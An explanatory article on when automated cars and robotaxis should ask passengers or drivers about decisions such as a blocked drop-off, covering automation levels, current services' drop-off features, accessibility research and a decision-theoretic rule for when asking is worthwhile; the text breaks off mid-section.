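# When an automated car should consult its passengers or its driver

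## Who is in the car, what can be decided, and what it means to ask

An automated car has hardware and software that can do some or all of the work of driving, such as steering, braking, watching the road and choosing when to change lanes. Some of these cars assist a driver who stays in charge. Others are robotaxis, which riders hail through an app and which have nobody at the wheel. Both kinds sometimes face a decision that the software can carry out but perhaps shouldn't make alone, because the right answer depends on something a person in the car knows or wants. Engineers then have to decide when the car should ask, whom it should ask, how long it should wait, and what it should do if nobody answers.

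Suppose a robotaxi is 300 metres from its destination when its software detects that a delivery van is standing in the drop-off bay. Safely and without help, the car can stop short and let the rider walk the rest, circle the block in case the van leaves, or wait in the street until it does. The best option depends on things the car's sensors do not measure, such as whether the rider has a heavy suitcase or a train to catch. The car also has little time to ask. It covers 300 metres in 36 seconds at 30 km/h and in about 22 seconds at 50 km/h, and the question, the answer and the start of the manoeuvre must all fit into that time.

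### The role of the person in the car

Whom the car may ask, and for what, depends on the role a person in the car already has. The usual reference for these roles is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere a human driver could go). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter here because each gives the person in the driver's seat a different role.

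At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while a driver supervises it, watches the road and takes over immediately whenever necessary. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, gives the rule of thumb, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". The version of Full Self-Driving that Tesla sells to car owners is a Level 2 system, despite its name.

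At Level 3 the system does all of the driving under certain conditions, and the person may look away from the road but must be ready to take over. When the system needs the person to take over, it issues a transition demand, also called a takeover request, and keeps driving for at least several seconds. SAE International compares the expected readiness to that of someone who notices a telephone ringing without having listened for it. A driver who falls asleep still has the duty to be ready but is not meeting it.

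At Level 4 the system drives and can bring the car to a safe stop by itself, so everybody on board is a passenger, including anyone sitting behind a steering wheel. Waymo's robotaxis work this way. Passengers have no duty to watch, answer or take over.

A person's role depends on which feature is in use, so it can change during a trip. Someone whose car has a Level 4 motorway feature is a driver on the way to the motorway, a passenger on it, and a driver again after the exit. The software therefore has to determine the person's current role before addressing them.

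The robotaxi with the blocked bay is a Level 4 case. In a Level 2 car, the driver would see the van and could steer somewhere else. The problem would rarely arise at Level 3, because the standard's examples of Level 3 are mostly motorway features, and the driver would normally already be in control 300 metres from a city address.

A Level 3 car may also carry a passenger. Large, Harvey and Burnett (2024), in *How Will Drivers and Passengers Interact in Future Automated Vehicles?*, put 18 pairs of drivers and passengers in a driving simulator with Level 3 automation on the motorway and let them do as they liked. Many played games or solved crosswords together, and some drivers missed their exit on the first drive, apparently because they were absorbed in the game. Passengers also gave help and advice while the driver was taking over. A passenger can distract the driver but can also help, and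 could answer a question about the destination while the driver watches the road.

### Strategic, tactical and operational decisions

Driving researchers commonly use three levels of decision that Michon proposed in 1985. Strategic decisions concern the trip, such as whether, when and where to go, and by which route. Tactical decisions concern manoeuvres in traffic, such as overtaking, changing lanes or choosing a speed. Operational decisions are the moment-to-moment corrections of steering and braking, including split-second reactions to sudden obstacles. Five everyday choices illustrate how the level of a decision affects whether the car should ask.

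| Choice | Kind of decision | Time available | What a person in the car could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the station's side entrance instead of the front | Strategic | Minutes | Where they actually need to be |
| Take the toll road or the slower free road | Strategic | Minutes | How they weigh money against time |
| Stop short of a blocked bay, circle or wait | Partly strategic, partly tactical | Tens of seconds | How far they can walk, and whether they are in a hurry |
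| Pass a truck parked in the lane | Tactical | Seconds, or longer if the car can wait behind it | From a supervising driver, a second look at the road ahead; from a passenger, little |
| Brake for a child who runs into the road | Operational | A fraction of a second | Nothing |

SAE International excludes strategic decisions from its definition of the driving task and leaves them to the user. According to *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021), the user can make them directly or by setting objectives that the automation pursues. Regulators divide the decisions in much the same way. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Under the January draft, summarised in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global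 Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an active system performs all tactical and operational functions.

This suggests that the car should ask people about strategic decisions and make the rest itself. That rule is a reasonable start, but it does not fit the blocked bay well. A kerb 40 metres short of the bay is the same destination on a map, but not for a rider who cannot walk 40 metres. *Compensating for the Absence of a Required Accompanying Person* (2022), which describes a design for a car that carries people who would otherwise need a companion, classes the special needs of riders with motor impairments at the point of exit as tactical, along with the moment at which the doors unlock. So a manoeuvre that is purely tactical in the planning software can determine whether the trip serves its purpose.

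It is also somewhat unclear who "the user" is. In a robotaxi fleet, SAE International's standard allows the timing, the route and even the destination to be chosen automatically, in line with purposes that the user defines. The user in this case is the dispatcher or the dispatching company, and the rider is a passenger. The standard does not entitle the rider to a say in where the car stops, so the company that designs the service decides whether to offer one.

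### Where the system can drive, and how it stops

Every system at Levels 2 to 4 has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its manufacturer designed it. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that drives only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The edge of the domain is not always sharp. In another example, a Level 3 motorway feature needs visible lane markings. When they fade for a short stretch, it uses its map and the vehicle in front instead, but when they fade again and stay faded, it issues a transition demand.

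A robotaxi that finds a van in its drop-off bay is still within its domain. The system can handle the street, the speed and the weather as well as before, so the van is no reason to require a human driver. A transition demand is appropriate at the edge of the domain or after a fault in the car. Questions about preferences mostly come up well within the domain, while the system is working normally.

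If a trip cannot or should not continue, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. At Level 2 this is the driver's job. The same is true in principle at Level 3, although some systems can do it themselves when, for instance, there is a free hard shoulder. If the driver ignores the transition demand and there is no shoulder, the car may only be able to make a controlled stop in its own lane with the hazard lights on. A Level 4 system must be able to reach the minimal risk condition without help, by stopping in its path, leaving the traffic lanes or returning to its depot.

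The default action, which is what the car does if no answer comes in time, can be any ordinary manoeuvre, and it should not always be this emergency stop. If a robotaxi's rider does not reply about the blocked bay, the car can circle the block once. Stopping in the traffic lane would endanger everybody behind over a small inconvenience to one rider.

### Notification, consultation and handover

A car can address a person in three ways, which designers and journalists often confuse. They differ in what the person must do, how quickly, and who is driving afterwards.

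| | What the person must do | How fast | Who drives afterwards | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Nothing | No limit | Whoever drove before | Nothing changes |
| Consultation | Supply a choice or a fact | While the options are still open | The car | The car carries out its default action |
| Handover | Take over the driving | At once at Level 2, within seconds at Level 3 | The person | The car stops as safely as it can |

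"There is a van in the drop-off bay" is a notification. Adding "Shall I stop here or go round the block?" makes it a consultation. "Please take over" starts a handover, which makes sense only if the car has a steering wheel and someone fit to use it.

Much of what robotaxis now tell their riders is notification. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi*, Deng and colleagues (2026) interviewed riders in China and took 22 rides themselves. They found that near the end of a trip, the system tells riders to get ready to leave and warns them of traffic around the car. Even a message about a blocked bay can be just a notification. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) played such a message to people in a simulated driverless car and had them rate it, but did not collect any reply that could have changed where the car went.

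A consultation can go wrong because of the question asked. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) contains an invented teaching case about a robotaxi collecting a passenger at a hospital. The car chooses a bay around the corner because stopping at the entrance is restricted. The app asks, "Is this pickup convenient for you?", and the passenger selects "no". The car then pulls into the entrance and blocks an ambulance for two minutes until a remote operator moves it. The passenger answered honestly about their own convenience, which was all the app had asked about. They could hardly have known that the answer might send the car into an emergency access zone.

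The car should offer only options that its software has already found lawful and safe. This also fits the view of the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*). A rider who picks a kerb from a menu should not become liable for the stop, because the car is still doing the driving.

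Handover is the most demanding of the three, because the person has to work out what is going on and act on it at the same time. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, therefore normally requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after a transition demand before it begins to stop itself. The information people need in that time varies. In the simulator study by Large and colleagues, drivers and passengers talked mostly about speed and steering during routine takeovers, but in an unexpected emergency takeover they talked more about which lane to be in and how far it was to their exit. A car could give both facts with the demand so that the driver doesn't have to look for them.

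Two cases do not fit neatly into the table. The person in a Level 2 car is still the driver, so they remain responsible when the system consults them ("Change lanes now?") and keeps steering. A Level 4 car nearing the end of its motorway section may invite the person in the driver's seat to take the wheel. SAE International does not class this invitation with the Level 3 demand, because the person can ignore it and the car will still stop safely. The invitation works as a consultation, and a handover begins only if the person accepts.

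### Context and connection

Engineers call a car context-aware if its behaviour depends on the circumstances as well as on the triggering event. The circumstances relevant to deciding whether to ask are the road (is there a legal gap before the bay?), the trip (is this a station or the rider's home?), the occupants (who is on board, what are they doing, can they walk?) and the time left before an option disappears. Research systems usually cover only some of these. Hamid and colleagues based their context-sensitive messages on the importance of the event and the passenger's activity, whereas *Compensating for the Absence of a Required Accompanying Person* proposes that the car include its passengers in the situation model it uses to plan its movements.

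A connected car also receives information from outside. Other vehicles can report the van before the robotaxi's cameras have the bay in view. Kerb and traffic data can show whether another bay is free and how long a lap of the block will take. A data link also lets the car reach a remote assistant, a member of the company's staff who answers the car's queries from a distance without driving it. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a commentary from a European partnership for intelligent transport, describes robust data links as critical under the new UN rules for monitoring, software updates and reporting events. It does not list finding somewhere to stop among the reasons.

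For the blocked bay, a connection mainly gives the rider more time. If the report of the van reaches the robotaxi 1.5 kilometres from the bay instead of 300 metres, then at 30 km/h the rider has three minutes to think instead of 36 seconds. But a van that another car noticed ten minutes ago may have driven off since, and a robotaxi that relies on the old report will then interrupt its rider about a bay that is free.

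## A blocked drop-off: what today's services do

Operators' rider guides and riders' reports suggest that the car seldom asks riders what to do when a drop-off is blocked. The software finds another place to stop, and riders learn from the app about the walk to their destination. Riders can influence the choice of stop mainly when they book, or by tapping a button once the car has stopped. The degree of influence varies between Waymo in the United States, Apollo Go and Pony.ai in China, and Tesla.

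### Choosing the spot before the trip

A Waymo rider enters a destination, and the app proposes a nearby drop-off spot. The rider can choose from a list of alternatives or move the spot by hand on a map, which has a satellite view. The car's software still determines where the car can stop. Waymo warns on its help page that the car may not stop where a human driver would have, and that even a spot set by hand may leave the rider with a walk. The trip summary shows the walking time before the rider orders the car.

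The same page lists what can keep a car from reaching the exact spot, including road closures, construction, heavy traffic, parked cars, cyclists and parking rules. Some of these obstacles are foreseeable. A no-stopping kerb is on the map when the rider books, and a city may announce a closure days ahead. But a delivery van can pull into the bay a minute before the robotaxi does. Only questions about unforeseeable obstacles like this have to wait until the trip.

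Waymo has long been strict about where its cars stop. In an account of two days of rides in its driverless vans, Tech Brew (2021) noted that Waymo would not let someone out in a fire lane, though a taxi driver might. If the exact location was unavailable, the rider had to accept a nearby spot and walk.

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, gives riders less choice. Most of what follows on the Chinese services comes from Deng and He, who interviewed 18 riders in October and November 2025 and also rode in three cities. Sixteen had used Apollo Go and three had used Pony.ai. All were aged between 19 and 29, so the interviews cover few of the people who find a long walk hardest.

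Several riders complained that the cars pick up and drop off only at fixed points, which they called "invisible bus stops". A rider in Shanghai said the walk to one could take ten or even twenty minutes, and she had to work out which was closest herself. A rider in Wuhan ran after a car that drove past him on its way to the exact pick-up point. Another rider liked the fixed points because human drivers sometimes call to change the meeting place at the last minute, and Apollo Go does not.

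Fixed points at least let the operator check each one beforehand, which is harder when riders can stop anywhere. One interviewee, who had used Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide, chose his own drop-off point in the app on one trip. The car let him out beside 200 metres of guardrail, and he had to walk along the road with traffic passing close to him. The app's map had not shown the guardrail, and he had no way to tell the car to drive a little further.

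In this case the car did what the rider had chosen, and the result was still bad. Asking him again on arrival would not have helped much if the car had used the same map. The rider knows where he wants to go and how well he can walk, but he needs the car to tell him what lies between the kerb and the door.

### When the spot turns out to be unusable

A Waymo rider can still change the drop-off during the trip. According to the help page, the rider opens "My trip", swipes up, taps "Edit trip", picks a suggested spot or adjusts the map, and taps "Next". These five steps are easy enough ten minutes from the destination, but they are a lot to do in the last 300 metres, particularly for someone who has only just seen the van.

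If the rider does nothing, the car itself looks for a place to stop. When this involves a walk, the app only notifies the rider, giving an estimated walking time and directions to the destination.

Waymo has also added a "Pull ahead" button for use on arrival, which Waymo's *Announcements* describes in an undated entry. A rider who finds the spot unsuitable can tap the button once in the app or on the car's screen, and the car then looks for another spot nearby. The single tap suits a rider who has little time, but it doesn't indicate whether the rider wants to avoid a puddle, needs a lower kerb or has to get closer to a particular door. If that door is 40 metres behind the car, pulling ahead makes the walk longer.

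Pony.ai's app lets the rider be more specific, at least at pick-up. Deng and He found that they could drag the car's target position on the map, though only forwards or backwards. They had to guess how far a movement on the screen would take the car on the street. A scale in metres, or a few marked spots to choose from, would solve this. Deng and He also wondered who would be responsible if a position the user chose caused a problem. That worry is smaller if the software accepts only lawful and safe positions.

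A car can also stop away from the pick-up or drop-off point when nothing is blocking it. One Apollo Go rider reported that his car stopped about 50 metres ahead of the pick-up point, and then 30 to 50 metres beyond the drop-off point. The rider has to walk the extra distance, just as he would if the bay were blocked.

Tesla's robotaxi service has changed in a similar way to Waymo's. Teslarati reported that the first update of its app let riders move the pick-up point, which had previously been fixed. The update also added walking directions for places where the car cannot stop at the door. The *Cybercab Rider Guide*, which covers the car Tesla built for this service, tells passengers to change the destination in the mobile app. The car's touchscreen has buttons for pulling over and calling support.

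These functions help only if the car can stop somewhere. In August 2026, Electrek relayed complaints from a rider who had taken three Tesla robotaxi rides in one day. On the second, the car missed the drop-off and support staff had to drive it to the destination manually. On the third, it kept driving past the place until his group gave up and walked. We can't tell from one rider's posts how often this happens, but they show why a default such as "go round the block" needs a limit. After one or two failed attempts, the car should stop at the nearest suitable kerb or ask the passengers what they prefer.

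### Asking early and remembering the answer

Tesla took a different approach in the cars it sells to private owners. In October 2025 it released version 14 of its Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), with a menu called Arrival Options. The driver uses the menu to select a parking lot, the street, a driveway, a parking garage or the kerbside. The procedure is fairly clear from the release notes, reprinted in Electrek's *Tesla releases FSD v14, first major update in a year*. After the driver enters a destination, the software works out which options suit it and selects one as the default. The driver can keep that selection or change it on the centre display, and the car then stores the preference for that destination.

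With this menu, the car in effect consults the driver long before it needs the answer. The driver can respond at any time during the trip without being interrupted, and the car uses the default if the driver ignores the menu. A driver who wants the driveway at home has to choose it only once, so each trip takes less effort as the car collects answers.

A stored answer is less useful when the bay is blocked. If a driver always chooses the kerbside at the station, the car has no record of whether their second choice is the parking garage or another lap of the block. The driver's preference may also have changed, because someone who usually travels alone might be bringing an elderly parent today. Tesla could reduce the first problem by storing a second choice, but the car would have to ask again to find out about a change like this.

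Later versions offer the choice closer to arrival. According to TeslaMagz, a small trade site, version 14.3.4, released in 2026, shows a message with the planned stopping place as the car nears its destination, and displays parking choices on the map. A driver who sees that the bay is full can pick something else before the final manoeuvre begins. Of the deployed functions described here for driverless or supervised cars, this is the closest to a consultation about a blocked drop-off, although the prompt appears on every trip, whether or not something is in the way.

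Offering these choices on a map would work slightly differently in a robotaxi. The Tesla driver can steer past the van if the choices appear too late. But the driver is also supposed to be watching the road, and a map full of parking symbols is a distraction. A robotaxi passenger can study the map without having to watch the road, but can't correct a bad choice by steering.

Waymo also collects one preference in advance. Riders can switch on "Minimize walking time", which, according to Waymo's *Accessibility features*, makes the car pull up on the rider's side of the street. Riders may still have to walk for a few minutes. Tesla's stored preference is tied to a place and Waymo's to a person, but neither captures the circumstances of a particular trip, such as heavy luggage or a sprained ankle.

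Some of the riders Deng and He interviewed described how much they wanted a car to ask them. One wanted a pop-up asking about special needs, but not a questionnaire before every ride. The Shanghai rider wanted to enter only her origin and destination and let the system work out the best stopping places. A third said that if the car stopped suddenly, it should explain why and then ask whether he wanted to change the route. These wishes are compatible, since a car could store preferences that rarely change, choose ordinary stops itself and ask only about unusual ones.

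| Service | Before the trip | During the trip or on arrival | Does the car ask about the stopping place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Rider accepts the proposed spot, picks another or sets one on the map | Rider can edit the spot, or tap "Pull ahead" after arriving | No, the app tells the rider about the walk |
| Apollo Go | Rider chooses among fixed points | Interviewees could not add unplanned stops | None of the interviewees described such a question |
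| Pony.ai | Rider enters a pick-up point and a destination | At pick-up, rider can drag the target forwards or backwards | Only in the sense that the rider may adjust the pick-up |
| Tesla robotaxi | Rider enters a destination and can move the pick-up point | Rider can change the destination in the app | No, the rider has to start the change |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Driver can change the default type of stopping place | Parking choices appear on the map near the destination | Yes, with a default if the driver does nothing |

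The entries for Apollo Go and Pony.ai describe the services as riders found them up to January 2026, and both companies may have changed their apps since.

### Three-tenths of a mile from the hotel

In May 2026 a Waymo robotaxi carrying Sam Schwartz and his wife stopped in downtown San Francisco, about three-tenths of a mile (nearly 500 metres) from their hotel, and went no further. Schwartz, who published a book on self-driving technology in 2018, had come to the city to ride in Waymo's cars. In a video he posted, a support employee tells him by phone that a "huge blockage" is keeping the car from the hotel and that he can request another ride, "probably Uber or Lyft". The couple walked, although Schwartz's wife is disabled and has trouble walking long distances.

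Waymo gave Business Insider a more specific explanation (*Waymo Self-Driving Car Stalls, Rider Advised to Use Uber or Lyft*, 2026). It said its operations team had learned of planned protest activity and placed a restriction that halted the car. The spokesperson did not respond when asked which protest. Waymo refunded the fare and said it was looking into how it could have served the rider better. It also said it suggests other means of transport when its cars cannot reach a destination.

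So the trigger was a decision by Waymo's own staff. The passengers had no part in choosing where the ride ended, and the car stopped by default. Yet the couple knew that one of them could not easily walk 500 metres, which mattered a great deal. It would have helped to ask them where along the edge of the restricted area they wanted to get out. They might have picked the point closest to the hotel, or a street where another taxi could easily collect them.

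The phone call also gave them little to base a decision on. Someone who hears of a "huge blockage" cannot tell whether it will clear in five minutes or last all afternoon, and so cannot judge whether to wait. If the employee could see that the cause was a restriction for a protest and when it would end, telling them so would have been more useful than naming a competitor.

Waymo did not say in its explanation when it placed the restriction. If the restriction was already in place when Schwartz booked, the app could have told him that the car would not reach the hotel, and he could have chosen differently before getting in. If Waymo added it during the ride, the car could have asked him what to do as soon as its route became impossible.

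Waymo has offered riders more than this in the past. On a 2024 help page, it said that if a car stopped and could not continue on its own, it would send roadside staff within a few minutes to drive the rider to the destination. That page is two years older than the incident and may not have been meant to cover a car held back by a restriction. But a passenger who has difficulty walking needs the same help whether a fault or a protest stopped the car.

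### What sixty metres means to different riders

For some riders, a drop-off 60 metres from the door is clearly worse than one in front of it, though a software developer might reasonably treat the two as nearly equal because most people walk that distance in under a minute. *Understanding needs and challenges with regard to pick-up and drop-off zones* (Weidig, Kanat, Harth and colleagues, 2025) describes a Ford-funded study in which 25 people who use assistive devices worked through realistic street situations at a Michigan State University site. Fourteen used manual wheelchairs, five used motorised wheelchairs or scooters, and six used walking aids such as canes or walkers.

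In one test, participants ranked four places where a vehicle might collect them. The nearest was across a strip of grass. The two safest, a bus stop and a parking lot, were the furthest away, and the fourth was an intersection. Only one person, who used a walking aid, ranked the nearest place first. Most said they were not comfortable travelling over grass. When the researchers asked them to imagine heavy traffic, three quarters of those who had chosen the intersection switched, most often to the parking lot.

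Another test more closely resembled a shifted drop-off. The researchers blocked the dropped kerb that led to the vehicle and asked participants how they would get around it. Most participants with walking aids (83%) went straight over the kerb. All motorised wheelchair users and 79% of manual wheelchair users took a longer route through a parking lot with its own dropped kerb. Most wheelchair users considered a kerb with grass behind it impossible to cross.

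In a third test, participants said how far beyond the pick-up zone they would go to wait at a bench. Only 31% of the men and 11% of the women would go to the furthest bench, 54 metres away, but in bad weather 77% of all participants would have gone 110 metres to a covered bus stop. Among the people with walking aids, 83% needed somewhere to sit while they waited, but none of those with motorised wheelchairs did.

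These numbers come from small groups (11% of the women is one person) and concern waiting for a vehicle, not getting out of one. The differences between the groups still matter when the bay is blocked. Suppose the car can stop 60 metres short of the bay, beside a smooth pavement with a dropped kerb. A person in a motorised wheelchair may hardly notice the change, while a person with a cane may find the distance tiring. If the car stops ten metres short but beside a high kerb, the cane user can step up, but the wheelchair user may be stuck in the road. A rule based on distance alone would be wrong for one of them in each case.

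The car's sensors may detect a walker or a folded wheelchair, but not how far its owner can go that day. Some of these riders will have a human driver to talk to, because Waymo's wheelchair-accessible vehicles are driven manually. But people who use a cane or tire quickly can also ride in the driverless cars.

The study also suggests that people may choose better if the car lists the options and describes them. When the participants first had to find their own way around the blocked kerb, 46% chose the parking lot. The researchers then pointed out all four accessible routes and repeated the question, and the share rose to 67%. Everyone who changed their answer switched to the parking lot. "The bay is blocked. I can stop 60 metres before it, where there is a dropped kerb and no road to cross, or go round the block, which takes about four minutes" gives a rider more information than "Is it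 all right if I stop here?"

### Asking while there are still options

In both the hotel case and the blocked bay, the passengers learned of the problem when few options were left. With information from outside the car, they can learn of it earlier. Suppose a station has a drop-off bay in front and a side entrance on another street, and the turn for the side entrance is 800 metres before the bay. A robotaxi driving at 30 km/h must commit to stopping at a kerb 60 metres short of the bay when it is 100 metres from the bay, and to circling the block when it is 20 metres from the bay.

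| Option | Time to answer if the car learns of the van 1,500 metres before the bay | Time to answer if it learns of it 300 metres before |
|---|---|---|
| Side entrance | 84 seconds | None, the car has passed the turn |
| Kerb 60 metres short of the bay | 168 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Lap of the block | 178 seconds | 34 seconds |

The early report gives the rider more time and a third option, which may be the best one for someone with a suitcase. Each option has its own deadline, so the car should remove the side entrance from the screen once it has passed the turn. Circling the block is a convenient default because it stays available longest, so the car can wait for the rider's answer without losing that option.

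The van may leave before the car arrives, so the car can ask a conditional question: "If the bay is still blocked when we get there, would you prefer the side entrance or the kerb just before it?" This works well if the rider chooses the kerb, because the car can still use the bay if it turns out to be free. It works less well if the rider chooses the side entrance, because the car has to turn off before it can see the bay.

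Uber has tried something very similar with human drivers. *Suggested Drop-Offs for Smarter POOL Trips* describes a pilot in Washington, San Francisco and Los Angeles for shared rides, where one passenger's destination on a one-way or blocked street can force everyone in the car to go round the block. As the car approaches, the software checks for a better place to stop. If it finds one, it notifies the rider and shows how much time the change would save. The rider can tap to accept the new spot, which updates the driver's navigation, or ignore the message and keep the original drop-off. This is a complete consultation, with a trigger, an addressee, a reason for the suggestion and a default. It was easier to introduce than it would be in a robotaxi, because the driver and passenger could sort out the last few metres by talking.

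When a city plans a closure, a service can ask the rider even earlier. San Francisco has barred robotaxis from parts of its northern waterfront for Fleet Week in October 2026, from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m., Friday to Sunday. Taxis and ride-hailing cars with drivers may still enter. CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* reported that the city's transport agency warned that robotaxi passengers' trips might be cut short. Since the boundaries and hours are public, an app could show riders at booking how far they would have to walk after drop-off and let them decide whether to take a robotaxi.

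Good data about the kerb would help with these problems. A map that records only where stopping is legal would have shown the drop-off behind the guardrail as acceptable. It would also need to record barriers, dropped kerbs, grass and crossings. Weidig and colleagues recommend that future vehicles also take account of live traffic and weather. Deng and He propose a drop-off function that would interpret requests such as "stop nearby" and check the surroundings for safety, accessibility and convenience before responding. So far this is a design proposal, based on what their riders found missing.

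Patents address some of the same problems, though a patent does not show that anyone uses the invention. Two from January 2023 deal with the effect of a stopped car on others. In the first, the car estimates how much it is inconveniencing another road user and moves to reduce the inconvenience. In the second, it works out whether there is a queue at a pick-up or drop-off point and decides whether to join it. Such estimates could help a car choose its default action, because waiting in the street for the van to leave may suit the rider but hold up everyone behind.

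In research on cooperative driving, cars also share their passengers' preferences with each other. In one proposal, cars approaching a junction without traffic lights report how urgently their passengers want to cross, and an auction assigns the crossing times. The same method could decide which of two robotaxis gets the last empty bay when one carries a commuter and the other carries someone with a walker. However, riders who can claim priority for free have a reason to exaggerate their need. Charging for priority would discourage that, but the commuter might then outbid the person who cannot walk far.

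## Calculating when a question is worth asking

Even with time to ask and several options to offer, a car should not ask about every blocked bay. If nearly everyone who travels to a certain stop would rather walk the last 60 metres, the question only annoys them. A short interruption is worthwhile when riders' preferences differ and a wrong guess would cause them a lot of trouble. Decision theory gives a way to weigh the annoyance of being asked against the harm of a wrong guess, and researchers worked out much of the method for office software.

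### Act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people make appointments from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted an appointment, or opened the calendar and filled in the details.

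Horvitz based this choice on expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If p is the probability that the user wants the appointment, then:

expected utility of acting = p × (value of a wanted action) + (1 − p) × (value of an unwanted action)

The formula for doing nothing has the same form. On a graph with p along the bottom, each formula gives a straight line, and the two lines cross at one point. To the right of that point, the program should act.

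Asking adds another line. A user who wants the appointment is slightly worse off if the program asks first, because they have to answer. A user who doesn't want it would usually much rather get a question than a calendar that covers their screen. Asking is therefore often best for middling values of p, which gives two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

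The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window bothers someone concentrating on another task more than someone idly reading email, so the program should be surer before it acts when the user is concentrating. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the program should act at a lower probability.

LookOut also had a default for users who did not reply. It waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. A moving car cannot do the same, because it still has to go somewhere. At the blocked bay, it has to replace "do nothing" with a second manoeuvre, such as circling the block.

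### The rule for the blocked bay

Suppose the robotaxi can either stop at a kerb short of the bay or circle the block, and p is the probability that the rider would rather walk. If the car does not ask, it picks the option with the lower expected loss, L.

Asking costs c, the burden of the interruption. Let r be the chance that the rider gives a correct answer in time. If they do, the car does what they want and there is no further loss. If they don't, the car carries out the option it would have picked anyway, and the expected loss is again L. This gives:

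- expected loss without asking: L
- expected loss with asking: c + (1 − r) × L

Asking is better when c + (1 − r) × L is smaller than L, which simplifies to **c < r × L**. The car asks only if this condition, called a consultation threshold, is met, and otherwise decides alone. Decision theorists would call r × L the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Designers of AI assistants still use the same comparison. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the assistant asks only if the net value of asking is higher than the value of acting at once.

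The following numbers are invented. One unit of loss is about as bad for the rider as a minute's delay. A wrong detour has a loss of 4, because a lap of the block takes four minutes. A wrong short stop has a loss of 10, because the rider has to walk when they didn't want to. Asking the question has a loss of 1, and r is 0.8. The expected loss is then 10 × (1 − p) for stopping short and 4 × p for circling.

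| Probability that the rider would rather walk | Loss if the car stops short | Loss if it circles | Loss if it asks | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 1.16 | Circle |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.40 | Ask |
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.56 | Ask |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.40 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 1.20 | Stop short |

Without asking, the car should circle if p is below about 0.71 and stop short if it is above. Putting each loss into the rule shows that asking is better than circling when 1 < 0.8 × 4 × p, or p is above 0.3125, and better than stopping short when 1 < 0.8 × 10 × (1 − p), or p is below 0.875. The car should ask when p is between these limits. It should ask even if it is 85% sure that the rider would walk, because a wrong short stop is much worse than a wrong detour.

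Now suppose that the rider uses a wheelchair and that a wrong short stop has a penalty of 60, perhaps because the kerb has no ramp. The lower limit stays the same, but the upper limit rises to about 0.98. The car may stop short without asking only if it is almost certain the rider is happy to get out early.

If the rider is absorbed in a film and the interruption costs 2 instead of 1, the range shrinks to 0.625–0.75. With the original costs of 10 and 4, L is at most about 2.86, so r × L is at most about 2.29. If a question costs more than that, as it might when the rider is asleep, the car should not ask at all.

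### How the time available changes the result

The chance of an answer depends on how long the rider has to respond. This example also uses an invented assumption, that riders take 15 seconds on average and their answer times follow an exponential distribution. Under that distribution, a rider who hasn't answered yet has the same chance of answering in the next second, however long the car has already waited.

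A robotaxi that detects the van 300 metres before the bay has 24 seconds before it must commit to the kerb. About 80% of riders would answer in that time, which gives the r of 0.8 used above. If the car detects the van only 150 metres before the bay, it has six seconds, and r falls to about 0.33. r × L is then at most 0.94, less than the cost of the question, so the car should decide alone whatever p is. If another vehicle reports the van when the car is still 1,500 metres from the bay, nearly every rider can answer, and the car should ask if p is between about 0.25 and 0.9.

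Suppose there is a 50% chance that the van will have left by the time the car arrives. Asking early interrupts the rider every time but gives a useful answer only half the time, so its expected gain is 0.5 × L − 1. If the car waits until it can see the bay, it asks only when the bay is blocked, and the expected gain is 0.5 × (0.8 × L − 1). Asking early would be better only if L were above 5, which is impossible with these values. If there is a 90% chance that the van will stay, asking early is better whenever asking is worthwhile at all.

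This comparison leaves out the side entrance, which the car can offer only if it asks early.

### Asking, waiting and buying time

So far the car has asked once, waited until the deadline and then carried out its default action. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, studied longer sequences of steps, which they call transfer-of-control strategies. "Control" here means the authority to make one decision. In the blocked bay example, these strategies are consultations, because the car keeps driving throughout.

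The idea of calculating when to ask came from failures in the Electric Elves, software assistants that a research group at the University of Southern California used to reschedule meetings, order lunch and choose presenters. Each assistant had to judge, for instance, whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The original version learned from examples when to ask, but then waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues waited at the meeting place. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided alone. One assistant then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time had run out. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

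Scerri and colleagues write strategies as strings of letters. H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to answer, after which the agent decides. D is an action, such as postponing the meeting, that allows more time for the decision but has drawbacks of its own. In the strategy HDHA, the agent asks, postpones the meeting, gives the human more time to answer and finally decides alone. They compare strategies by calculating the expected utility of each from how good the human's and the agent's decisions are, how likely the human is to answer by a given time, how much is lost by waiting, and how much is lost by taking action D.

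A few of their results apply directly to cars:

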